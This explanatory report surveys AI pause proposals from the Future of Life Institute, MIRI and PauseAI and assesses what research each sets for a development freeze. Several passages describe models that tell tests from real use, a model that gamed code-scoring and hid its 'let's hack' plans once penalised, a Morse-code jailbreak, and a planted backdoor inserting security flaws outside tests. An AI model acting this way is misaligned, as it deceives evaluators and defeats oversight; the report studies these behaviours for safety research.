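# What AI pause advocates proposed that researchers do during a development freeze

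## What a development freeze is, and how to judge a research plan for one

A development freeze is a deliberate halt to, or limit on, making artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable. Since March 2023, campaign groups and research institutes have called for freezes of varying length and strictness, and in 2026 laboratory employees asked for the tools to slow development if that becomes necessary. Nearly all of them are concerned with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and they usually argue that safety research needs time to catch up. This report covers who has said what researchers should do during a freeze, and what they proposed.

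Some of the work during a freeze needs no special plan, because most safety researchers would presumably continue what they were already doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of that work. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and sets priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use and preparing society for failures and misuse. But it was written for a world in which development continues. A freeze changes which models exist, which experiments are legal and how much time researchers have, so its advocates need to provide more than a list of open problems.

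### Training, and what a freeze would stop

A frontier model is a neural network, a program in which connections of varying strength join many layers of simple units. Programmers choose a training procedure that finds these strengths, called weights, rather than setting them by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in stages. Developers first gather and clean an enormous collection of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed this data to the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers continue with smaller, chosen sets of examples, or reward the model for outputs they want and penalise it for others. Building a leading system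 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The usual measure of a training run is FLOP, short for floating-point operations: the total number of additions, multiplications and similar steps that the chips perform. For a language model, a common estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest known run that Epoch AI lists is the one for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though at that rate of growth newer models have probably passed it.

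A freeze can limit training runs by the amount of computation they use, measured in FLOP, because very large runs need very large data centres, which inspectors can find. But in the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. A limit on large pre-training runs alone would let some of that progress continue. A ban on all training would also stop some safety research, because developers use post-training to make models behave better.

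### Alignment, interpretability and open weights

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard partly because developers reward what they can measure, which may differ from what they want, and because a model that behaved well on the training examples may behave differently in a new situation. Alignment is also hard to check, because good test results may be weak evidence of how a model will behave after release if it can distinguish tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues report models now do more often.

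Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Anyone with the weights can look at hundreds of billions of numbers, but it is hard to work out what they do. Success would give researchers a second kind of evidence that does not rest entirely on how a model behaves during testing.

For this, researchers need a model's weights, but the companies behind most frontier models keep the weights private and sell access to the outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and study. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Because nobody can recall weights after release, university researchers could study models fairly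 close to the frontier from the first day of a freeze without asking a company, unless the terms of the freeze forbade it. People who want to remove the safeguards would have access to the same models.

### Pause, halt and slowdown

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) counts three things as slowing AI: reducing the speed of progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. For a research plan, how a freeze ends matters more than what it slows, because the ending determines how much time researchers have and what they must deliver.

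A pause has a stated length or an exit condition, which must be met before development may resume. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Six months is long enough to test existing models and draft safety rules, but few research programmes start and finish in that time.

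A halt has no end date, and its supporters expect it to last years or decades. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty drafted by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training and some research until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets the training limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Researchers would have time for slow projects and for training new researchers, but they would be unlikely to get a stronger model to study.

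In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately limited pace. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario of this kind, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040. Researchers would keep receiving stronger models to study and to use as assistants, and would have to judge whether each new one was safe to build.

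The exit condition can determine which field of science a freeze is meant to advance. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, describes variants of an indefinite halt that end with progress in alignment, lie detectors, human uploads (detailed computer simulations of particular human brains) or the enhancement of human intelligence. A freeze that ends with uploads needs neuroscientists at least as much as machine-learning researchers.

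The main proposals and statements appeared in this order:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause.
- Autumn 2025: the same institute followed with a statement for a prohibition on superintelligence, to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
- November 2025: MIRI published its draft treaty.
- June 2026: Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said that developers should establish a verifiable way to slow or pause if AI systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage, as The Irish Times (2026) reported.
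- 9 July 2026: the AI Futures Project released Plan A. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".
- 28 July 2026: laboratory employees published a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted senior executives among the signatories.
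- September 2026: in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier laboratories to coordinate their pace while problems of alignment remain unsolved.

Anthropic and the laboratory employees asked for the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. The employees' letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists three uses for the time: addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. These are aims, and a researcher would still have to work out how to pursue them.

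### Five questions for every plan

How far a proposal gets from aims to work is something a reader can check. Five questions serve for that here:

1. Do the authors name a task, as opposed to a quality that they would like AI systems to have?
2. Do they give a method, so that a competent researcher would know how to begin?
3. Do they say which people, computers and models researchers could use under the freeze? Rules strict enough to stop dangerous development may also stop the experiments.
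4. Is there a test by which an outsider could tell that the work is finished? One candidate is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
5. Is there evidence that the task can be done, such as a partial result or a success on a smaller model?

These five questions are this report's own, and no advocate has agreed to them. A freeze may still be a good idea if its research plan does poorly on them, since someone may have good reasons to stop first and choose the research later. A trivial task can also satisfy all five. Exploratory science often begins without a clear method, let alone a clear endpoint, and in ordinary times it would be unreasonable to object. Failing the fourth question is harder to excuse when a plan makes a research result the condition for ending the freeze, because without a test for that result, nobody could say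 when development may resume.

### A worked example: "make models interpretable"

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers to make existing systems "interpretable", one of eight qualities it listed in a single sentence. The word describes a finished product but doesn't specify any work a researcher could start on.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends roughly that researchers choose a task by asking what the understanding is for. His team at Google DeepMind had hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but now works on objective proxy tasks, which are measurable exercises linked to a concrete safety goal. One suitable goal is to get trustworthy test results from models that can tell a test from real use. The task is then to find the internal signal that separates the two in a particular model, suppress it, and see how the model behaves.

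Nanda also points to a method. When researchers at Anthropic studied this problem in a Claude Sonnet model, simple activation steering proved more effective than complex techniques. Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text. In a basic version of steering, researchers write several hundred pairs of prompts, alike except that one of each pair looks like a test, and record the activations h at a chosen layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

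v = mean(h in test prompts) − mean(h in realistic prompts).

During a new test, researchers replace h with h − αv. They increase α until the signal fades, but stop before the model's ordinary abilities suffer.

Steering requires running a model but not training one, so a FLOP limit on training does not restrict it. An open-weight model with 400 billion weights, at one byte per weight, takes up 400 gigabytes, so it fits on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. MIRI would leave clusters of up to that size outside its monitored facilities and compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Half a dozen people with machine learning experience could plausibly do the work.

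A finishing test needs cases where someone knows the right answer. Suppose a second team makes twenty copies of the model and tosses a coin for each. On heads, the team fine-tunes the copy (trains it a little further) to write sound code when a prompt looks like a test and to insert a security flaw otherwise. On tails, it fine-tunes the copy on harmless material. With ten million tokens per copy, the formula above gives 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a four-hundredth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Without knowing the results of the coin tosses, the steering team must then sort the copies into the two groups using only prompts that look like tests. The work is finished when the steering team sorts at least eighteen of the twenty correctly and clearly beats a rival team that can read only the outputs. Guessing would get at least eighteen right about once in 5,000 attempts. Other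 thresholds would work if someone sets them beforehand.

The Anthropic result is encouraging evidence that the task can be done, because it concerns a large commercial model. It is not conclusive, since a flaw that a team has planted may be easier to expose than one that arose in ordinary training. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, still lists evaluations that work on models that can tell they are being tested among the urgent priorities.

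This task is far narrower than interpretability as a whole. A team that passed would have shown that one method exposes one kind of hidden behaviour in one model, and anyone who hoped to understand models completely could fairly object that the goal had changed. An advocate who made interpretability a condition for resuming training would still have to say which other tasks must succeed, and on which models.

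## The Future of Life Institute: from the 2023 letter to the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that has campaigned on large-scale risks from new technologies since 2014. Its president, Max Tegmark, is a physicist who does AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The institute's staff wrote the open letter of March 2023 with advice from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and from the heads of several nonprofits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories only learned of the letter when someone asked them to sign it. Although more than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, a small group devised its research plan.

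### What the letter asked for

The pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On the FLI open letter* that companies could go on collecting data, fine-tuning GPT-4 and connecting it to other software, and would presumably also use the spare computing power for GPT-4. Safety researchers would have kept access to the best existing models and possibly gained some hardware.

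The Future of Life Institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write and adopt shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols, and any system that followed them had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote to that phrase, the institute cites the OECD AI Principles, which require that AI systems do not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", a much easier standard to meet. Cars pose a risk that most people accept as reasonable, but no manufacturer could show beyond a reasonable doubt that its cars will never hurt anyone.

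Testing alone would not get a laboratory to the stricter standard. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a single failure. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After passing 10,000 tests, the model could still fail 0.03% of the time, which would be 30,000 failures a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Even that estimate assumes that the tests resemble what users will type. The institute did not specify which harms counted, how rare they had to be or who would decide whether a doubt was reasonable.

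In its one sentence on research, the institute asked developers to refocus on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". These eight qualities overlap, since a system probably couldn't be trustworthy without being accurate and robust. The institute didn't rank them, so a laboratory with six months would have to choose which to work on first.

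Developers were also to work with policymakers on governance. The institute's minimum list was long for half a year:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real content from synthetic and of tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
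- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that a pause would help build the political will for them. It gave no estimate for the research on the eight qualities.

It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, a technology for joining genetic material from different sources. Scientists had halted experiments because of possible hazards. At Asilomar, leading scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and designed rules that let others go ahead. The institute credits this with the progress in biotechnology that followed.

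Asilomar is a fair model for the safety protocols but a poor one for the research. Biologists already knew ways to contain an experiment, such as sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They had to match the containment to the risk, which experts can start to do in a few days of discussion. AI companies could likewise have agreed on which tests to run before training a larger model and which results should stop them. But no meeting could have made GPT-4 interpretable. In the University of Florida's *Weighing the great AI pause*, Barbara Evans, a professor of law and engineering, points out that a moratorium presumes people can learn how to deal with the risks while it lasts.

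### The April 2023 policy brief

Three weeks after the letter came the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments on what they could do whether or not the laboratories paused. It has seven recommendations:

1. Accredited outside auditors should certify high-risk systems before release, including general-purpose models and models trained with large amounts of computing power. Their tests should cover possible weaponisation and unethical behaviour.
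2. Governments should give companies access to large amounts of specialised computing power only after a comprehensive risk assessment, and suppliers should have to check who their customers are.
3. Each country should have an AI agency with the power to set thresholds for oversight, require impact assessments and enforce the rules. It should also make companies keep records of safety incidents.
4. Developers of general-purpose AI should be strictly liable for harm, which means that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
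5. Developers should have to watermark their models, either by inserting information into the weights or by training the model to react to specific triggers, so that they can identify whoever leaks a copy.
6. Governments should spend significantly more on technical safety research.
7. Governments should fund research and standards that let a reasonable person tell whether online content is synthetic, require chatbots to disclose what they are, and make AI systems put the user's interests first.

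This list is nearly the same as the letter's, but it omits the institutions for coping with disruption. The seventh recommendation also helps explain "loyal", the oddest of the eight qualities. The institute worried that a developer could profit from a system that quietly steers its user towards a certain airline, brand or drug. It wanted AI systems to observe the duties of loyalty and care that the law imposes on financial advisers and lawyers.

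The sixth recommendation is the one about research. By the institute's figures, private investment in AI came to nearly $100 billion in 2022, while only about 100 people worldwide worked full time on making AI safe and aligned. (The institute thought that the second figure was probably a lower bound.) The US National Science Foundation had set up AI research institutes in many disciplines, but none of them worked specifically on the large-scale risks of powerful systems. The institute wanted public money for three fields:

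- Alignment, which it defined as technical mechanisms for ensuring that systems learn and perform in line with people's expectations, intentions and values.
- Robustness and assurance, meaning design features that keep critical systems reliable in unexpected circumstances and let their operators evaluate them.
- Explainability and interpretability, meaning mechanisms by which an opaque model reports the logic behind its output in an understandable way.

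The institute's only target was for national AI laboratories to devote at least 25% of their resources to technical safety projects. A US taskforce and a former British government adviser had proposed these laboratories to give researchers shared computers and data. The institute didn't propose a budget, an experiment or a result that researchers should reach by a certain date.

That is normal for a funding recommendation, and a research agency could have turned it into a call for proposals, but the agency would still have had to specify the tasks. The definition of explainability shows why. A model's report of its own logic is another output, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers would need an independent way to check the report, and most of their work would be finding one.

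The number of researchers is also a problem. A hundred researchers working for six months provide 50 person-years, or about 17 for each field. Laboratories could have added their own engineers, as the letter implied they should, but newcomers need time to become productive. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* advertised fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs in AI existential safety. Doctoral work takes years, so such fellowships help more in a long halt than in a six-month pause.

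### Why six months?

In the spring of 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending the year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety, had some sympathy for slowing down. But in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked the signatories why the pause should last six months, rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume.

A friend of Aaronson's in academic AI, who had signed the letter, offered an answer. Researchers had started writing papers about ChatGPT's safety problems, but a few months later OpenAI released GPT-4 and made the papers obsolete. Now they were writing about GPT-4 and expected the same to happen again. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough time to get papers into conferences.

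A decent argument for a pause is that careful measurement of a model takes months, and the results lose much of their value if a different model is in use by the time they come out. The Future of Life Institute made the same argument about policy in its brief, conceding that its recommendations might not be fully achievable in six months but adding that a pause "would hold the moving target still". A completed round of studies on GPT-4 would have been worth having, but it would have fallen far short of protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

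Several people supported the letter's direction but thought the pause too short. Zvi reported that Nate Soares of MIRI signed because he saw it as a step in the right direction, although he thought it did not go far enough. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. My Thai, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, said that six months was "obviously not long enough" for making AI systems understandable, safe and trustworthy. Evans estimated that the US Congress can take five years or more to create a new regulatory framework, and that the regulations take another five to seven. She also objected that some risks only become visible as researchers develop the technology further.

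For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, most of them among the letter's first signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories in person. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. They wanted to give cautious companies some cover, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

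Struckman and Kupiec got different answers when they asked what should happen next. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted more work on explainable AI and did not want regulation to inhibit research. The technology executive Alessandro Perilli wanted someone to be able to scrutinise training data and methods, but did not want OpenAI to stop. Phillip Isola of MIT would have been more comfortable with advanced development happening only in a research setting. The sample is small and consists of people who chose to reply, so it cannot show how common each view was. Still, if the early signatories had shared a research plan, it would probably have come up.

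Zvi suggested that researchers could have developed a better test of whether a model might pose an existential threat. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) had tested GPT-4 for this before its release, but on a version substantially weaker than the final one. Less than two weeks after the release, OpenAI also gave GPT-4 plug-ins, which let it use other software. A much better test would cost a tiny fraction of what training costs, but people needed time to design it and agree on it. They could have built on ARC's test and tried the new one on GPT-4. Zvi nevertheless valued the pause almost entirely for its symbolism and as practice in coordination, and expected it to have very little direct effect on progress.

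The institute itself described the pause as mainly for policy. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) interviewed Tegmark six months after the letter. Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mostly wanted to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown. He argued that larger models should wait so that policymaking could catch up, and that companies should have to convince an authority that their systems are safe, as drug companies must convince the US Food and Drug Administration.

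This reversed the order of the plan. In March, the pause was supposed to give people time to write safety standards. In September, The Decoder quoted Tegmark as saying that agreement on the standards "will naturally cause the pause", because companies would have to stop until they met them. The April brief had already summarized the letter as a call to pause until laboratories had protocols that ensured safety. Such a rule removes Aaronson's question about the six months but makes the question of when to resume more pressing, because the pause would continue indefinitely if researchers didn't know how to demonstrate that a system is safe.

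In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* called for licences that developers would get only after proving their systems safe, secure and ethical. In the same release, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained that nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up or to guarantee that they behave ethically. Those two problems roughly match "accurate" and "aligned", the first and sixth of the letter's eight qualities.

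### The eight qualities as research tasks

Two years after the letter, some of the people behind it helped write a much more detailed agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). This was the first edition of the consensus, and the 2026 edition covers the ordinary work of the field. Tegmark, Russell and Bengio sat on the eight-member planning committee for the first edition. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 2025 agenda does not propose a pause, and it excludes policy research.

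Most of the eight qualities correspond to something in the document, but only roughly, because it has its own categories. The right-hand column below adds one way an outsider might check progress.

| Quality in the 2023 letter | Related research in Song and colleagues | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Training models to confabulate less, that is, to invent fewer falsehoods | Error rate on new questions with known answers |
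| Safe | Measuring how much a model helps people to do something dangerous | Difference in success between people with and without the model |
| Interpretable | Explaining behaviour from a model's internal workings | Blind detection of behaviour that another team has planted |
| Transparent | Letting outsiders test a model thoroughly without access to its weights | An outside team completes an audit and others can repeat it |
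| Robust | Finding unfamiliar or hostile inputs that make a model fail | Skilled attackers fail within an agreed time and budget |
| Aligned | Finding loopholes in the goals that developers set | The model solves the intended problem even where cheating would score higher |
| Trustworthy | Verifying that a system meets its specification | Others can check the proof or repeat the tests |
| Loyal | Preventing models from learning to pander to users, and balancing the preferences of different people | Advice stays the same when the user's opinion or the developer's profit changes |

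Some of this would fit into six months. An uplift study, for instance, measures how much an AI system helps people with a task. Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups, let only one of them use the model, give both the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and compare the success rates p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

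n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If the model raises success from 10% to 20%, n is about 200, so the study needs 400 volunteers. A competent team could do that in half a year, and during a pause the result would still describe the strongest model when it came out.

Alignment is harder to schedule. Song and colleagues describe an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, the system learned to hide them and kept exploiting the scoring. A team with a six-month deadline could easily have seen the plans disappear, stopped there, and reported success.

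Testing robustness has a similar difficulty, because testers have to think of the input that breaks the model. One system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. Song and colleagues conclude more generally that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. They also want researchers to estimate how likely each promising method of control is to succeed, and mention an MIT group's programme for making such estimates when weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones.

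A standard of reasonable doubt would need estimates of that kind, and in May 2025 researchers still had to produce them. The institute had asked for protocols that met the standard within six months. More than two years later, three of the letter's main backers were helping to explain why nobody could meet it. Nobody had paused, so researchers had spent those two years on one new model after another. A pause might have helped them, but these are problems of method, and six months with no model newer than GPT-4 would probably not have solved them.

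### What happened to the 2023 list without a pause

The governance measures made more progress than the research. In March 2024, the institute's executive director acknowledged in *The Pause Letter* that AI companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre, 2024). But by then President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. Aguirre still wanted shared protocols with independent audits, liability, and public funding for technical safety research.

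Safety protocols now exist, though they are weaker than the institute had in mind. Song and colleagues note that by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published a framework that ties its decisions about releasing a model to an assessment of the model's risks. Each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it, whereas the letter called for a common set of protocols under outside supervision. In its December 2025 scorecard, the institute found that companies' safety practices fell short of their public commitments.

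Audits are at an earlier stage. Outsiders test frontier models, as ARC did with GPT-4, but Song and colleagues still list the infrastructure for thorough external testing as an open research problem. Ideally, it would hide the weights from the auditors and the tests from the developer. Researchers know that such systems are possible, but someone has to build them and decide how much access each kind of test requires. The mandatory certification in the April brief depends on this work.

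Public institutes are the clearest success. Staff from government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France contributed to the 2025 consensus, along with an official from the EU's AI Office. Most of these institutes study and test models but cannot stop a release, so they are not the national regulators that the Future of Life Institute recommended. In the United States, states have passed their own safety laws, while bills for a federal regulator of frontier AI were still before Congress in early December 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

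Liability law has changed least. Aguirre found "little-to-no legal liability" for companies whose systems people misuse, and the European Commission has since dropped the AI liability directive that the institute had supported. The strict liability that the April brief proposed for developers of general-purpose AI has not become law.

Pause advocates proposed watermarking both to identify synthetic content and to trace leaked models. Some companies mark synthetic images and text, and the EU AI Act requires such content to be detectable. Tracing leaks matters less than it did in 2023, since several developers now publish the weights of models only months behind the frontier.

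Public money is also available for safety research. One source for the 2025 consensus is a list of priority research areas from the British institute's Challenge Fund. This funding falls short of a guaranteed quarter of a national laboratory's resources.

Governments and companies put much of the list in place while development continued, though usually in a weaker form than the institute wanted. This took years, which supports the critics who said six months was too short, and it did not require a freeze. Aguirre would reply that regulation has advanced but the technology has advanced faster. That is a serious argument for slowing down, but it concerns the pace of governments and adds no work for researchers.

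### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had a much broader group of supporters than the 2023 letter. The thirty-word statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that people can build such a system safely and keep it under control. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters. The institute's list of open letters later showed 134,015 signatures.

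The 2025 statement drops the 2023 letter's six-month limit, protocols, eight qualities and governance list, and sets only a two-part condition for lifting the prohibition. Companies could go on training stronger models as long as these stayed below superintelligence, so researchers would keep getting new systems to study, but what they were trying to understand would keep changing. Someone would also have to forecast which training runs might cross the line, which is itself a research problem, because a developer who found out afterwards would already have broken the rule.

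Pollsters could at least measure public buy-in. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) reported that 64% of Americans polled for the institute thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute did not say how much support would be enough to lift the prohibition.

Scientific consensus is harder to establish. A survey could do so only after people had agreed on whom to ask, what majority counts as broad, and what evidence the experts should have seen. There was certainly no consensus in 2025. Song and colleagues cite a finding that some experts considered losing control of AI within several years implausible, while others considered it likely.

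The supporters did not see the missing details as a flaw. In Hardin's release, Russell described the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz argued in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* that the Statement's purpose was to make it common knowledge how many people object, which does not require a concrete short-term policy. That is reasonable for a thirty-word text, and a longer one would probably have lost some signatories.

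But the Statement makes lifting the prohibition depend on a scientific result, whereas the 2023 letter set a fixed minimum of six months. Under the Statement, somebody has to produce evidence that would persuade the experts. Bengio comes closest to giving a research aim. In the same release, he wanted scientists to find a design for AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even if its goals go wrong or someone tries to misuse it. This is the same kind of goal as the eight adjectives in the 2023 letter.

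## PauseAI and David Krueger: stop first, choose the research later

The Future of Life Institute gave researchers a list of tasks, though it mostly named qualities that AI systems should have. PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups that has campaigned for an international freeze since spring 2023, has worked out in some detail how governments could stop AI development, but it has written very little about what researchers should do afterwards. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who does AI safety research, argues that the world should stop AI first and decide later what to do with the time.

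### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty that every UN member would sign. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would approve the release of AI systems after testing them. It would also approve training runs above a size limit, which PauseAI suggests setting at one billion weights. The agency's third duty is the only one about research: "Periodic meetings to discuss the progress of AI safety research." PauseAI does not say who would attend, what they would discuss or what they could decide. The same document lists nine ways to detect a forbidden training run, from energy monitoring to rewards for whistleblowers.

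Under the proposal, nobody could train a general system with more than 10¹² weights, more than 10²⁵ FLOP or capabilities beyond GPT-4's unless its safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 threshold with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. It also asked for a faster treaty process that no single country could veto, and kept the line about meetings. PauseAI (2026) would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if the research has succeeded and the system is safe, for instance because they object to its values.

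The licences would affect safety researchers more than PauseAI acknowledges. A model with a billion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up a gigabyte and fits on a phone. The blind test described earlier, in which one team plants flaws in copies of a model and another looks for them, used a model 400 times that size. If the agency counted fine-tuning as training, the team planting the flaws would need permission for every copy. The agency could approve harmless experiments in bulk, but someone would have to write a rule allowing that. PauseAI also wants to limit the publication of better training algorithms. Methods that make models behave better often also make them more useful, so someone would have to decide which safety papers could be published.

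PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* distinguishes the group's demand from the six-month pause of 2023. The group's pause would last until there is a good enough consensus that people know how to build aligned AI, however powerful, and can do so carefully and democratically. Further down, the group says development should resume when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". These two conditions call for different research. A proof would require mathematics and a precise definition of safety, whereas researchers could reach a consensus without a proof by running experiments until they had persuaded most sceptics.

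PauseAI accepts that neither may ever happen. It warns that alignment "may be unsolvable", in which case nobody should ever train such systems. Unless someone proved that alignment is impossible, the pause could become permanent without anyone noticing, because even thirty years without a working method would be only weak evidence of impossibility.

PauseAI has an answer to the complaint that safety researchers need stronger models to study. The agency could approve some larger training runs, so that researchers could learn from bigger systems "if we can assure their safety". Researchers want the bigger systems partly to learn how to assure safety, but the agency could avoid this circularity by moving up in small steps, because a model slightly larger than one that people understand well should require much less assurance than a superintelligence. PauseAI doesn't say how large the steps should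 be or what evidence would justify one. If researchers could not make enough progress this way, PauseAI would fall back on augmenting human intelligence.

The group's leaders would probably reply that a research plan isn't their job. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", a way to buy time for humanity to orient itself. PauseAI usually leaves policy writing to organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI. It has spent less than $600,000 in three years building a constituency that politicians will notice, and da Rui and Fournes think such a movement needs one clear demand. This division of labour is sensible, provided that somebody else takes on the research plan. People who follow the movement know about the gap. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post about one of its demonstrations,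 lists open questions, including how useful extra time with current AI would be for alignment research and how anyone would know when it was safe to proceed.

### Elmore's "Pause World"

Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, a separate organisation, has described what life under a freeze might be like. Her "Pause World" has democratic oversight of AI, a proper scientific consensus about it, and time to enjoy the benefits of narrow systems, for example by running real trials of new cancer treatments. Under each heading she lists questions that people would still have to answer:

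- Is alignment possible, or must AI stay below a certain line forever? What would be a principled basis for that line?
- Is it ethical to use AI that may be sentient, and could people get the same capabilities from machines that are not?
- How should society treat people who can no longer trade their labour, and which work should humans keep even if AI could do it?
- How much inequality of wealth can a society take?
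- Can world leaders consult AI systems without compromising their own judgement?

Elmore presents these as open questions and does not claim to have a research plan. Most of them would take several university departments decades to study, and some are for voters to decide, though research can inform their decisions.

The question about the line comes closest to a task, because Elmore adds that people would have to say when they expect certain capabilities to emerge and how they would test those hypotheses. A team could measure a capability, such as finding flaws in software, in models trained with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, then publish a prediction for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and check it against existing models. If such predictions kept failing, a FLOP limit would be a poor guide to what a model can do, and the treaty would need a different kind of line.

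Her best argument is that if companies stopped releasing larger models, independent researchers could catch up, repeat each other's experiments and form a view that doesn't come from the companies. She says academic journals are so slow that peer-reviewed work generally covers models at least a year old, and that the people who know the newest models work for the AI industry or depend on it. That last claim is a little exaggerated, since Bengio, Russell and Krueger all hold university posts.

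This is a real benefit, and nobody has to choose a research topic in advance to get it. But it depends on how long the freeze lasts. If a paper takes a year to appear, six months would not be enough for one round of studies, let alone for replies and corrections. Researchers would also need access to companies' private models, and a ban on new training would not by itself provide it. Elmore assumes that companies would no longer have proprietary control, which would take a separate law.

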